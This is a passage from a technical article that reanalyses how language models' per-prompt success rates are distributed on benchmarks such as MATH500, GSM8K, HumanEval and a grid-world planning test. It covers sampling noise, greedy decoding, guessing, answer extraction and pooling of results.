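Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by estimating how much the gap between two models' success rates varies from problem to problem. The estimates used only five answers per problem and were compared with a reference based on 1,000 answers per problem from each model. Without the correction, the estimate had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. Adding problems did not help because every problem contributed the same bias.

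Other scores based on measured rates have the same problem. A model with *p* = 0.6 on every prompt has an outcome consistency of 0.04, as Rabanser and colleagues define it. If an analyst calculates the score using rates from five runs, it averages about 0.23, which makes the model look considerably more consistent than it is.

The correction gives a better estimate of σ², but it leaves the histogram distorted. Distributions with the same variance can have different shapes, so recovering the shape requires more information.

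### What a given number of runs can establish

The psychologist F. M. Lord studied this problem in the 1960s, as Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) recount in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. He wanted to know how test-takers' true probabilities of a correct answer were distributed when each person had answered only a few questions.

There is a strict limit on what the counts can reveal. The expected share of prompts with *c* successes in *k* runs is

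$$\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{k}{c}p^c(1-p)^{k-c}\right]$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of *p* up to $p^k$, so the counts depend only on the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^k$, which statisticians call the first *k* moments. The runs give no information about higher moments, as Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) point out in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. The average of $p^k$ is pass^k, so four runs per prompt can determine pass^4 but not pass^20, however many prompts the benchmark has.

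Very different distributions of success rates can share their first few moments, and so produce the same counts when each prompt is run only a few times. Suppose an analyst runs each prompt five times and finds one sixth of the prompts at each count from zero to five successes. The success rates could be uniform between 0 and 1. The same counts would also result if about 28% of prompts had *p* = 0.11, 44% had *p* = 0.5 and 28% had *p* = 0.89, or if about 8% had *p* = 0, 42% had *p* = 0.28, 42% had *p* = 0.72 and 8% had *p* = 1. The analyst could not tell whether the model is perfectly consistent on any prompt.

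A few runs per prompt are sometimes enough to recover the distribution of success rates. Tian and colleagues give the example of a large set of coins, each tossed twice, in which two heads, two tails, heads then tails, and tails then heads each occur a quarter of the time. The average bias must be close to one half. If the coins differed much from one another, matching pairs would be more common than mixed ones, so almost all the coins must be nearly fair. Two tosses per coin are enough here because they give the mean and variance of the biases, and a variance of zero means that all the coins have the same bias.

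The earth mover's distance measures the error of an estimated distribution as the average distance that the estimated success rates would have to move to match the true distribution. If every prompt has *p* = 0.5, the raw histogram has an error of about 0.19 with 4 runs per prompt and 0.06 with 50. Vinayak and colleagues show that, even with unlimited prompts, this error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

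They also analyse maximum likelihood, which finds the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. When there are very many prompts and few runs on each, its error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of runs per prompt. Tian and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error faster than this. But several distributions may fit the counts equally well, so a peak in the fitted curve may not exist in the true distribution. Assuming a Beta distribution gives a unique answer, but part of the fitted shape then comes from that assumption.

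### Greedy decoding

Many evaluators set the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) to make scores repeatable. If repeated runs give identical outputs, the histogram is perfectly bimodal for any model.

Greedy decoding takes the top token whether its probability is 99% or 51%, so the model may not have strongly preferred the answer it gave. In a long answer, greedy decoding also produces only one of many possible texts, and its final answer may not be the one the model gives most often under random sampling. Greedy decoding can therefore turn a prompt with *p* = 0.3 into a certain success or one with *p* = 0.7 into a certain failure.

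The decoding method can also change the average score. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with the average of many samples at temperature 1. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the small open model Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 67.7% with greedy decoding and 48.2% on average with sampling. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better with sampling, scoring 50.7% compared with 47.8% for greedy decoding. On a third benchmark, which of these two models scored higher depended on the decoding method. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these gaps may differ for current models.

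Rounding differences often keep greedy decoding from being fully repeatable, but the effect on correctness can be small. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran three hosted models at temperature 0 on tasks that required calling software tools, and between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks switched between right and wrong at least once. Rewording the requests without changing their meaning had a larger effect.

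Reasoning models can be much more sensitive to hardware and batch size because they write thousands of tokens, and each one is another chance for the text to diverge. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. The two models without long reasoning had standard deviations of about 2 points. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the variation on AIME'24 almost disappeared.

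Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens in reasoning models often have almost equal probabilities. In one example, "know" was more likely than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was more likely in another run (46.65% to 46.64%). The two answers differed from that point on.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, swapped only the software routine that computes a model's attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. The generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts, but many different texts can end in the same final answer.

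Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random picks, not the rounding differences between batches. Engineers can remove those differences, but this slows the system down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving system that produces identical outputs with an average slowdown of about 34%.

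With repeated greedy runs, unlike random sampling, an intermediate success rate therefore describes how often the server happened to be in a state that led to the correct answer. Runs made under the same conditions may all agree, so they can't count as independent attempts.

### Guessing, cut-off answers and marking

A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with *C* options has a success rate of 1/*C*. Wang notes that a model guessing on every question would produce a single peak at that value. Suppose a model always answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Its histogram has one peak at 1 and another at 0.25. Over four runs, guessing alone would produce a mix of correct and incorrect answers on about 68% of the guessed questions, or 27% of the whole set.

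Random guessing on four-option questions produces a peak at a success rate of 0.25, but the peak moves to 0.5 if the model can always rule out two wrong options before guessing. The peak can also be hidden if the model always chooses option A when it doesn't know the answer. If the correct answers are evenly distributed, the model will then succeed every time on a quarter of those questions and fail every time on the rest. Shuffling the options between runs would reveal the peak at 0.25.

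Guessing can explain only part of the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. One of their benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, usually has ten options per question, so pure guessing would put the peak at about 0.1, near the lower end of the histogram rather than in the middle. Another, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions and has no options to choose from.

Limits on answer length can also create intermediate success rates. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with greedy decoding and changed only the maximum number of tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the model scored 93.18% and hit the limit on 0.2% of questions. At 256 tokens, it scored 51.55% and hit the limit on 59.2%. With random sampling, the length of the working varies from run to run, so the same prompt could succeed when the working is short and fail when it is long.

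The software that extracts the final answer can have a similar effect. Verma marked the same answers with three extraction rules and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. In Indeed's tests, the software could not extract an answer from 31% of Llama 3 8B Instruct's step-by-step responses to biology questions, and it marked them all wrong. If a model uses the expected format on only some runs, its measured success rate will be intermediate even if its reasoning is the same each time. A wrong answer key instead makes a model appear to fail consistently on a question it reliably gets right.

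### Pooling models or questions

Some analysts pool results from several models to get more answers per prompt, which can make consistent models look inconsistent. Suppose two models each solve half the prompts every time and never solve the rest, and which prompts one model solves is independent of which the other solves. Their pooled success rate is 0 on a quarter of the prompts, 0.5 on half of them and 1 on the remaining quarter. The peak at 0.5 comes entirely from prompts that one model always solves and the other never does.

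Wang grouped models by accuracy, pooled each group's answers to each question, and fitted a Beta distribution to the resulting success rates. The fit was good, and the more accurate groups had more bimodal distributions. Models with similar accuracy tended to succeed on the same questions, so pooling probably distorted the shape less than in the example above. Still, the finding is about groups of models, and a single model's distribution could be more bimodal than its group's.

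Pooling questions creates a similar problem. If a model always solves 27 of the 45 questions on a topic and never solves the other 18, its accuracy on the topic is 60%. The topic would fall near the middle of a histogram of topic accuracies, although every question in it has a success rate of 0 or 1.

### Testing for two peaks: the case of DiagnosticIQ

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and boilers. Its 6,690 multiple-choice questions were generated from 118 expert-written rules, each linking a set of sensor readings to suitable repairs. The researchers calculated each model's accuracy on every rule and described the distribution as "strongly bimodal". They took this as a sign that models recognise familiar rules instead of working through the conditions in each question.

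Each data point in their histogram covers about 45 different questions, not repeated runs of one question. The distribution therefore shows which rules are easy or hard for a model, but not whether the model would answer the same question correctly twice.

The reported figures also do not support the description. On average, 18.8% of a model's rules had an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%, and 31.2% had an accuracy between 40% and 60%. A uniform distribution would put 20% of the rules in each of these groups, so the average distribution has more rules in the middle than a uniform one. In the plots for individual models, the strongest models' rules cluster at the upper end and the weakest models' rules cluster at the lower end, so each of these models has a single peak.

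The main argument for bimodality is that accuracy varies more between rules than it would by chance if all rules were equally hard. If a model had a 75% chance of success on every question, the standard deviation of its accuracy across rules would be about 0.07, but the measured standard deviation averaged 0.222. This shows that some rules are harder than others for the model, not that the distribution has two peaks. A Beta distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.222, for example, has a single peak (*a* ≈ 2.3, *b* ≈ 1.5). De Silva and colleagues also found about ten times as many rules with at least 90% accuracy as chance would produce, but that calculation also assumes that all rules are equally hard.

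They also report Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which is roughly

$$\frac{\text{skewness}^2 + 1}{\text{kurtosis}}$$

The bimodality coefficient is calculated from skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures how much weight it has far from the mean. Values above the usual threshold of 0.555, the coefficient for a uniform distribution, suggest two peaks. The average across models was 0.439. The paper states that two models exceeded the threshold, but it gives their values as 0.586 and 0.547, so only one did.

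Even a value above the threshold is weak evidence, because a lopsided distribution with one peak can exceed it. Beta(3, 1) has a mean of 0.75 and rises to a single peak at 1, but its coefficient is 0.56. The coefficient can also miss peaks at both ends. If a quarter of prompts have *p* = 0, half have *p* = 0.5 and a quarter have *p* = 1, the coefficient is only 0.5.

Hartigan's dip test, a common alternative from 1985, finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. A large gap is evidence of more than one peak. The test assumes continuous data, but success rates from four runs can take only five values, and each value forms a separate spike. With enough prompts, the test would reject a single peak even if every prompt had *p* = 0.5. It also does not show where the peaks are, so peaks at 0.25 (from guessing) and 1 could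 produce the same result as peaks at 0 and 1.

Counting peaks is a poor way to judge consistency. A very strong model might have a single peak, with almost all its success rates near 1, and still give the same result on nearly every repetition. The share of prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 is more informative, provided each prompt is run enough times to show that its rate is that extreme.

De Silva and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.896 between answers to questions from the same rule, which would mean that the rule almost entirely determines whether a model succeeds. But a standard deviation of 0.222 between rules implies a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3. Their confidence intervals also imply a correlation of about 0.2, because they are 3.2 times as wide when each rule is treated as one observation as when each question is. Most of the variation in correctness therefore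 lies within rules. It could come from differences between the questions or from randomness in the model's answers, and only repeated runs of each question could separate the two.

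## Histograms measured on existing benchmarks

Researchers have measured per-prompt success rates on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, planning and fault diagnosis. The distributions range from strongly bimodal to strongly diffuse, and two models with almost the same score can differ widely on the same set of tasks.

### Four benchmarks and the "random sampler" reading

The idea that a diffuse histogram indicates unstable reasoning comes from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They tested four open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Ministral 8B Instruct. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, reasoning step by step, at temperature 0.7.

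The four benchmarks differ in size, content and answer format as well as difficulty. MMLU-Pro has 12,187 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. GSM8K has 1,319 word problems with numerical answers. MuSR has 756 multi-step reasoning questions about stories. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, using a strict rule for whether the model followed them.

In the published density plots, all four models have success rates spread across the whole range from 0 to 1 on MMLU-Pro, IFEval and MuSR, while rates on GSM8K lie closer to 0 or 1. Based on this contrast, Zhang and colleagues liken models to random samplers on prompts that need strong reasoning. IFEval is a poor example of such prompts, because a model can fail it by ignoring an instruction, without making a reasoning error.

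They also found that Llama 70B was the most stable model on every benchmark, and suggested that larger models may reason more stably.

### Shares recovered from the standard errors

Density plots are hard to compare by eye when the average scores differ. Zhang and colleagues do not report between-prompt shares, but the standard errors they publish are enough to calculate them. With *n* prompts and 50 runs on each,

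$$n\cdot\mathrm{SE}^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{50}$$

For Llama 70B on GSM8K, *n* is 1,319, the standard error is 0.0045 and μ is 0.953. The left side is 0.0267 and μ(1−μ) is 0.0448, so σ² is 0.0263 and the share is 0.59. The table gives the share for all 16 combinations, with the average score in brackets. Each share could be off by about 0.03, because the published figures are rounded and the formula uses a measured spread that still contains a little counting noise.

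| Between-prompt share (score) | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 (95.3%) | 0.84 (63.4%) | 0.68 (80.2%) | 0.60 (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 (85.6%) | 0.74 (46.1%) | 0.59 (71.1%) | 0.35 (29.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 (90.2%) | 0.63 (53.0%) | 0.70 (71.2%) | 0.28 (50.9%) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.54 (84.9%) | 0.43 (36.3%) | 0.58 (49.8%) | 0.24 (50.8%) |

None of the four models has its highest share on GSM8K, the supposedly stable benchmark. Both Llama models have their highest share on MMLU-Pro, which Zhang and colleagues classify as diffuse.

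A second quantity, the average chance that exactly one of two runs on the same prompt is right, shows why the plots suggested otherwise. It equals $2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ and is at most 50%.

| Chance that two runs disagree | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 8% | 10% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 13% | 17% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7% | 19% | 12% | 36% |
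| Ministral 8B | 12% | 26% | 21% | 38% |

Results vary least on GSM8K, although for Llama 8B the difference from MMLU-Pro is negligible. Much of this stability comes from high average scores. If Llama 70B had the same success rate, 95.3%, on every GSM8K prompt, two runs would disagree only 9% of the time. The corresponding figure for MMLU-Pro is 46%. Differences in success rate between prompts reduce these figures to 4% and 8%, so these differences matter far more on MMLU-Pro.

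A high average also limits the shape of the histogram. With a mean of 95.3%, at most 9.4% of prompts can have a success rate of one half or less. Most prompts on an easy benchmark therefore have success rates near 1, whether or not the model reasons stably.

The calculation supports the diffuse reading on MuSR and weakens it on MMLU-Pro. For Llama 70B on MMLU-Pro, *p*(1−*p*) averages only 0.038. It is at least 0.09 for any prompt with a success rate *p* between 0.1 and 0.9, so fewer than half of the prompts can lie in that range. A Beta distribution with the same mean and share would put about 17% there. For Qwen 7B on MuSR, the average is 0.18, so more than half of the prompts must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The matching Beta distribution would put about 87% there.

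Qwen 7B and Ministral 8B both score about 51% on MuSR, but neither was guessing on every question. Guessing alone could produce that average only if every question had two options and a success rate of almost exactly 0.5, and counting noise would then give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 0.07. The standard deviations recovered from the table are much larger, at 0.26 for Qwen and 0.24 for Ministral. The models may still have guessed on some questions, which would add prompts to the middle of the histogram.

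The claim about model size holds for disagreement, which is lowest for Llama 70B on all four benchmarks, partly because that model also has the highest scores. Measured by the share, though, Qwen 7B is about as bimodal as Llama 70B on GSM8K and IFEval, with a tenth of the parameters. Results from only one large model can't separate the effect of size from the effects of training and accuracy.

### Two oddities in the same data

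Zhang and colleagues also report the gap between the best and worst of the 50 passes over each benchmark. If runs on different prompts are independent, this gap should be about 4.5 times the standard deviation of a single pass's score. The expected and reported gaps are both 2.3 percentage points for Qwen on GSM8K, and both 1.5 points for Ministral on MMLU-Pro.

The reported gaps for the two Llama models are larger than expected. Llama 8B has a gap of 18.6 points on GSM8K, where about 3 would be expected, and 10.0 on MMLU-Pro, where about 1 would be. Llama 70B has gaps of 4.8 and 3.9, compared with expected values of about 1.7 and 0.8. Something must have lowered or raised the results on many prompts in the same pass. One faulty pass out of 50 can change a measured success rate by at most 0.02, so it would barely change the histogram. Several faulty passes would lower the measured rates below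 1 on prompts that the model reliably solves, making the model look less stable than it is.

Some of the prompts in the lower peak, near 0, are also misleading, because even an easy benchmark contains errors. Zhang and colleagues took the 18 GSM8K prompts on which Llama 70B was right at most 10% of the time although its answers largely agreed in meaning. The test for agreement was loose, since answers split evenly between two meanings would have passed it. A manual check found that 44% of the 18 prompts were mislabelled or ambiguous. In one, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key adds 4 and 1 and gives 150, but the correct answer is 240.

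### Competition mathematics and the one-half rule

Wang collected roughly 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, enough to reveal success rates far lower than 50 runs can. Even weak models had success rates above zero on most of the hard questions. A histogram from five runs would have shown many of these questions as consistent failures.

If success rates follow Wang's Beta(μ, 1−μ) fit, half of the variance lies between prompts whatever the average score. The histogram is always U-shaped, but its middle shrinks as the average rises above 50%. The share of prompts with success rates between 0.1 and 0.9 is about 59% at an average of 50%, 20% at 90%, and 11% at 95%. A model's histogram can therefore change from diffuse to polarized just because its score rises, while the between-prompt share of variance stays the same.

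The rule is an approximation even in Wang's own data, where very weak models usually have a single peak. Wang pooled models of similar accuracy, so the shares recovered from Zhang and colleagues' data are a useful test of the rule on individual models. These shares average 0.56, close to one half, but range from 0.24 to 0.84. The rule is therefore a reasonable first guess for an unfamiliar benchmark, though it describes many benchmarks poorly.

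Wang also lists exceptions. Distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's outputs, tend to have less sharply divided success rates than other models at the same level of performance. Llama models running on vLLM, a common serving program, varied less between runs than expected, which Wang attributes to faulty settings. If that is right, the histogram would look more bimodal because of the settings, not the models' reasoning.

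One result from MATH500 favours task difficulty as an explanation for intermediate success rates. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and separated two sources of variation in their score difference. The standard error due to real differences in success rates from question to question was typically less than half of that due to randomness between runs. Models with similar scores therefore tend to have similar success rates on the same question. A question with an intermediate rate for one model will often have one for another, which suggests that the rate depends partly on the question. But Wang points out that current models learn from similar data by similar methods, so they may share weaknesses as well as a common scale of difficulty.

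### Programming

HumanEval checks programs with automatic tests, so there is no risk that software misreads a final answer. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) presented each of its 164 problems in five versions: the original text, three structured formats (JSON, Markdown and YAML), and a rewrite for clarity by a small language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted each of the 820 prompts ten times at its default settings.

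The model passed all ten attempts on 74% of the prompts and none on 7.4%. Another 9.3% had eight or nine successes, and each count from one to seven accounted for 2% or less. The distribution is clearly bimodal, with most prompts at the upper end.

GPT-4o averaged 88.6% on the original wording. If its success rate had been the same on every problem, it would have succeeded in all ten attempts on only 30% of them. Wang's rule predicts 71%, and the measured figure was 75%. The rule also predicts failure in all ten attempts on 1.6% of the problems, compared with 3.7% measured. These predictions are close for a single model on a benchmark not included in Wang's fit, though slightly more prompts than predicted fell at both ends.

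On the rewritten version, the average fell to 74.8%, mainly because complete failures rose from 3.7% (6 problems) to 18.3% (30 problems). The share of problems with mixed results fell slightly, from about 21% to 18%. A rewrite that loses or alters a requirement could have this effect, because the model would then reliably solve the wrong problem. By Zhang and colleagues' definition of stability, the model became slightly more stable even though its results were much worse.

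HumanEval has been public since 2021, so a newer model may have seen its solutions in training. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the 100 most recent problems on the programming site LeetCode for their five-run study. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of its runs but solved only 36.0% of the problems in all five, a gap of 17.8 percentage points and the largest of any model tested.

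Even with a gap of this size, Gemini 2.5 Flash's results were far from random. If every problem had a success rate of 53.8%, the model would have solved about 4.5% of them on all five attempts. Wang's rule predicts 28%, and the model's success rates were more bimodal than the rule predicts.

Zhou and colleagues expect the largest gaps in models with middling scores, but the average score alone does not determine the gap. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.8% of its runs, almost the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and solved 43.0% of the problems every time. Its gap of 9.8 points was a little over half the size of Gemini's.

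Their tables also allow an estimate of the between-prompt share for each model. The published variances are consistent with five-run counts only if they omit the factor of 5/4 in the paper's definition, so the estimates here restore it. Under the more detailed prompt, all 16 models had shares from 0.57 to 0.95. The four models that passed more than 80% of their runs had shares from 0.57 to 0.65, and the three that passed fewer than 45% had shares from 0.87 to 0.95. This is the opposite of Wang's finding that better models are more bimodal.

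The mix of problems could explain the reversal. Pooled over all models, 90.6% of runs succeeded on the problems that LeetCode rates easy, 62.2% on medium ones and 34.0% on hard ones. A weak model may always solve the easiest problems and always fail most of the others, while a strong model has more problems near the limit of its ability. The researchers also used a low temperature of 0.3 where they could, which may have made the success rates of all the models look more bimodal.

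Unreliable results in programming can also have different immediate causes. About 58% of the failed runs gave a wrong answer, 27% exceeded the time limit and 11% crashed. A model that always picks the right method but sometimes writes code too slow for the time limit would have an intermediate success rate.

Four of the 16 models were reasoning models. After adjusting for accuracy, Zhou and colleagues found no difference between the gaps of these four and those of the other 12 (*p* = 0.97 in a permutation test, meaning that almost all random groupings of the models differ at least as much). With only four reasoning models, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

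### Planning in a grid world

Unlike comparisons between benchmarks, comparisons on one benchmark can hold the tasks fixed. In *LLM-BabyBench*, Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same 320 planning tasks, three times each, at temperature 0.7. Each task describes a grid in text, including the position of every object and the effect of every action. The model must write a complete list of moves that takes an agent to a red ball without running into obstacles, and a program checks the list by executing it.

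Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 had almost the same average score, but their results were distributed very differently.

| Model | Average score | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2% | 67.2% | 11.2% | 7.5% | 14.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 74.9% | 51.6% | 26.6% | 16.9% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
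| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 17.5% | 11.6% | 19.1% | 51.9% |

Opus had mixed results on 18.7% of the tasks and Kimi on 43.5%. Wang's rule predicts 26% for Opus and 28% for Kimi, so Opus was more bimodal than predicted and Kimi much more diffuse. These counts imply between-prompt shares of about 0.65 for Opus and 0.23 for Kimi.

Which model is better depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. Opus is slightly ahead on a single attempt and well ahead when all three attempts must succeed. If one success in three attempts is enough, Kimi solves 95.0% of the tasks and Opus 85.9%.

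Both models faced the same tasks, so the benchmark's spread of difficulty cannot explain the difference in shape. Missing answers could explain only part of it. Kimi returned no answer on 28 runs, which Malek and colleagues counted as failures. Those runs could have created at most 28 mixed tasks, or about 9 percentage points of the 25-point difference.

The length of a task's shortest known solution measures its difficulty independently of the models' success. Opus solved 99.7% of tasks needing at most 10 moves and 22.2% of those needing more than 30. Kimi's success rate fell more gradually, from 88.2% to 36.4%. In item response theory terms, Opus has the steeper slope, which fits its more bimodal histogram.

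The simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' account, in which every extra step is another chance to go wrong, does not fit Opus's results well. If each move carried the same independent risk of error, a success rate of 22.2% on the longest plans would imply a risk of about 4% per move. Opus would then succeed on only about 75% of the shortest plans, but it succeeded on nearly all of them.

The written working of the two Claude models suggests a different mechanism. The models propose an L-shaped route, check the object list for obstacles, and shift the route by a row or column if they find one. This procedure works when a nearly direct route exists. Opus solved 99% of the tasks that required a detour of at most three moves and 5% of those that required 17 or more. A fixed procedure that suits some tasks and not others would produce per-task success rates near 0 or 1.

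Three failed attempts cannot establish that a model can never solve a task, because the success rate could still be as high as 63%, by the same 95% bound as before. Malek and colleagues treat such tasks as a deterministic part of failure, which is reasonable for the group but uncertain for any one task.

The shape of a model's histogram can also change from one test to another. In a second test, the models read a list of moves and predicted where the agent would end up. Kimi had mixed results on only 3.1% of these tasks and Opus on 14.7%, whereas in planning Kimi had the larger share. Part of this comes from Kimi's near-perfect score of 98.0%, compared with 92.1% for Opus. The models also differed in default reasoning settings and maximum answer length, so the results describe each model only as configured.

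### Diagnosing software faults

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on root cause analysis, the task of finding which part of a large online system caused a failure. Its 90 cases come from eight public datasets. In each case, the model receives records from before and during the failure, such as error logs and traffic measurements, and names the component most likely to be at fault.

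Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, each ran three times on every case. Each model worked in three settings: as an agent that queries the records in SQL, as an agent that writes analysis programs in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and in a single call with evidence selected by a program.

In the two agent settings, Luna had mixed results on 32% to 36% of the cases and Sol on only 7% to 8%. Average accuracy rose from 68.9% with Luna to 87.0% with Sol in the Codex setting, and from 68.5% to 84.1% in the SQL agent setting. The share of cases solved at least once rose much less, by 2 to 7 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from cases that Luna already solved on some attempts.

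On GSM8K the high average accounted for much of the apparent stability, but here Sol's higher average explains only part of the change from Luna. Luna's results imply a between-prompt share of about one half, as Wang's rule predicts. If Sol had the same share, its higher average would have reduced the mixed cases to about 17% with Codex and 20% with the SQL agent. Sol's actual figures imply a share of roughly 0.8. The exact share is uncertain because each setting has only six or seven mixed cases, but the drop in mixed cases from Luna to Sol is large.

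Consistent failures can also come from the information a model receives, because a model cannot reliably find a fault if its prompt lacks the necessary evidence, however well it reasons. In the single-call setting, Luna failed on every attempt in 26% of cases. In the agent settings, where it could choose what to read, this share fell to 14–16%, while the share of mixed cases stayed similar.

Luna's accuracy with Codex was 62%, 69% and 76% on its three passes over the same 90 cases, so a comparison based on one pass could have put it well ahead of another method or well behind.

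### Different causes of the same success rate

The stronger model in the fault-diagnosis study was more consistent, but the two models differ in ways outsiders cannot see, including their training. GSM8K and MuSR differ in difficulty, length of reasoning, type of answer and source. Even in the grid world, where the rules stay the same, longer plans are harder to find and take more text to write out. The observed patterns could come from any of these differences or a combination of them.

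Running each prompt more times would not show why a model sometimes fails. Suppose one model solves a prompt in ten steps and has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right. Its success rate is about 60%. A second model picks the right method 60% of the time and then carries it out perfectly. Both models produce the same distribution of right and wrong results after any number of runs, although they fail for different reasons. To find out which factors matter, researchers have to change one condition at a time while keeping the prompts and the model the same, or examine the answers themselves.

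## Experiments that change temperature, reasoning effort or wording

Some researchers have kept the model fixed and changed only the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the wording of the task or the token limit. Each of these changes can move success rates, sometimes from one end of the histogram to the other.

### Temperature

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, using the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on GSM8K and MuSR. As the temperature rose, the 8B model's success rates spread more widely between 0 and 1, while the 70B model's rates changed less. The prompts stayed the same, so the difficulty of the questions can't be the only reason the 8B model's histogram is diffuse.

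The larger model may have changed less because more of its success rates were already near 0 or 1. When a model answers a question with one of two tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 raises a success rate of 0.7 to 0.89. It raises a rate of 0.98 to 0.9999, a change too small to see in a histogram. The experiment can't separate this effect from a real advantage of size, because it covers only two models and reports no numbers beyond the density plots.

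Wang measured how temperature affects the difference in score between two models on the same question, using CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about short Python programs. At temperature 0.8, most of the variance in this difference came from randomness between runs, while at 0.2 most of it came from real differences between questions. The total variance was about the same at both temperatures.

For a single model, the total variance depends only on the average score. If that score stays the same, any fall in within-prompt variance must be matched by an equal rise in between-prompt variance. For a pair of models, the total also depends on how closely their success rates rise and fall together, so it could have changed. Wang notes that the usual pattern for the total did not hold at low temperature when models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

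Suppose a model answers two questions, each with a single token chosen from two options. At temperature 1, it answers the first correctly 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time. At temperature 0.2, these rates become about 12% and 88%. The average is still 50%, but the between-prompt share of the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.59.

On the first question, the wrong answer was already slightly more likely than the right one, and lowering the temperature widened the gap. The chance of four failures in a row rises from 13% to 61%, so an apparently intermittent failure now looks much more like a consistent one, although the model itself has not changed. Someone with a reliable way to check answers would do better to retry at the higher temperature.

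In longer answers, a low temperature can turn a prompt that usually succeeds into a consistent failure. Suppose the model starts with method A 55% of the time and method B 45% of the time, and that method A leads to a correct answer 20% of the time while method B always does. At temperature 1, the success rate is 56%. As the temperature approaches 0, where sampling becomes greedy decoding, the model almost always picks method A and then its most likely continuation, which is wrong, so the success rate falls towards 0.

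### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with a benchmark of 544 short prompts that most people find easy. Of these, 316 include an image. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill.

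The Google team ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools and with each provider's default sampling settings. Their main score is family pass^4, the probability that a model gets all 16 runs right when it attempts each of the four prompts in a family four times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest at 18.6%. Because small error rates compound over 16 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on pass@1 but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4.

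On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from consistent failures (no correct answer in six runs) and half from intermittent ones, but individual models differed greatly from this average. When Astra failed on a prompt, for example, it usually failed in every run. Its single-prompt pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so four runs would all be wrong on 2.1% of prompts and give mixed results on only 0.4%.

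GPT-6 Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, had a pass@4 of 85.4% and a pass^4 of 60.9%, so four runs would give mixed results on 24.5% of prompts. If Luna had succeeded at its average rate of 74.8% on every prompt, four runs would have given mixed results on 68% of prompts. Wang's Beta rule predicts 34% for Luna and about 4% for Astra, which is ten times Astra's measured figure, so both models were more bimodal than the rule predicts.

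Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that had caused trouble, so these figures do not describe easy questions in general. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. An original prompt on which all five models had a success rate of 0.95 would have had a 64% chance of being kept. At 0.99 the chance would have been 18%, and a prompt that all five always solved could never have been kept. The selection therefore removed much of the peak at 1 that an ordinary set of easy questions would produce. Most of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the prompts were not chosen to make those models fail.

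### More reasoning on the same prompts

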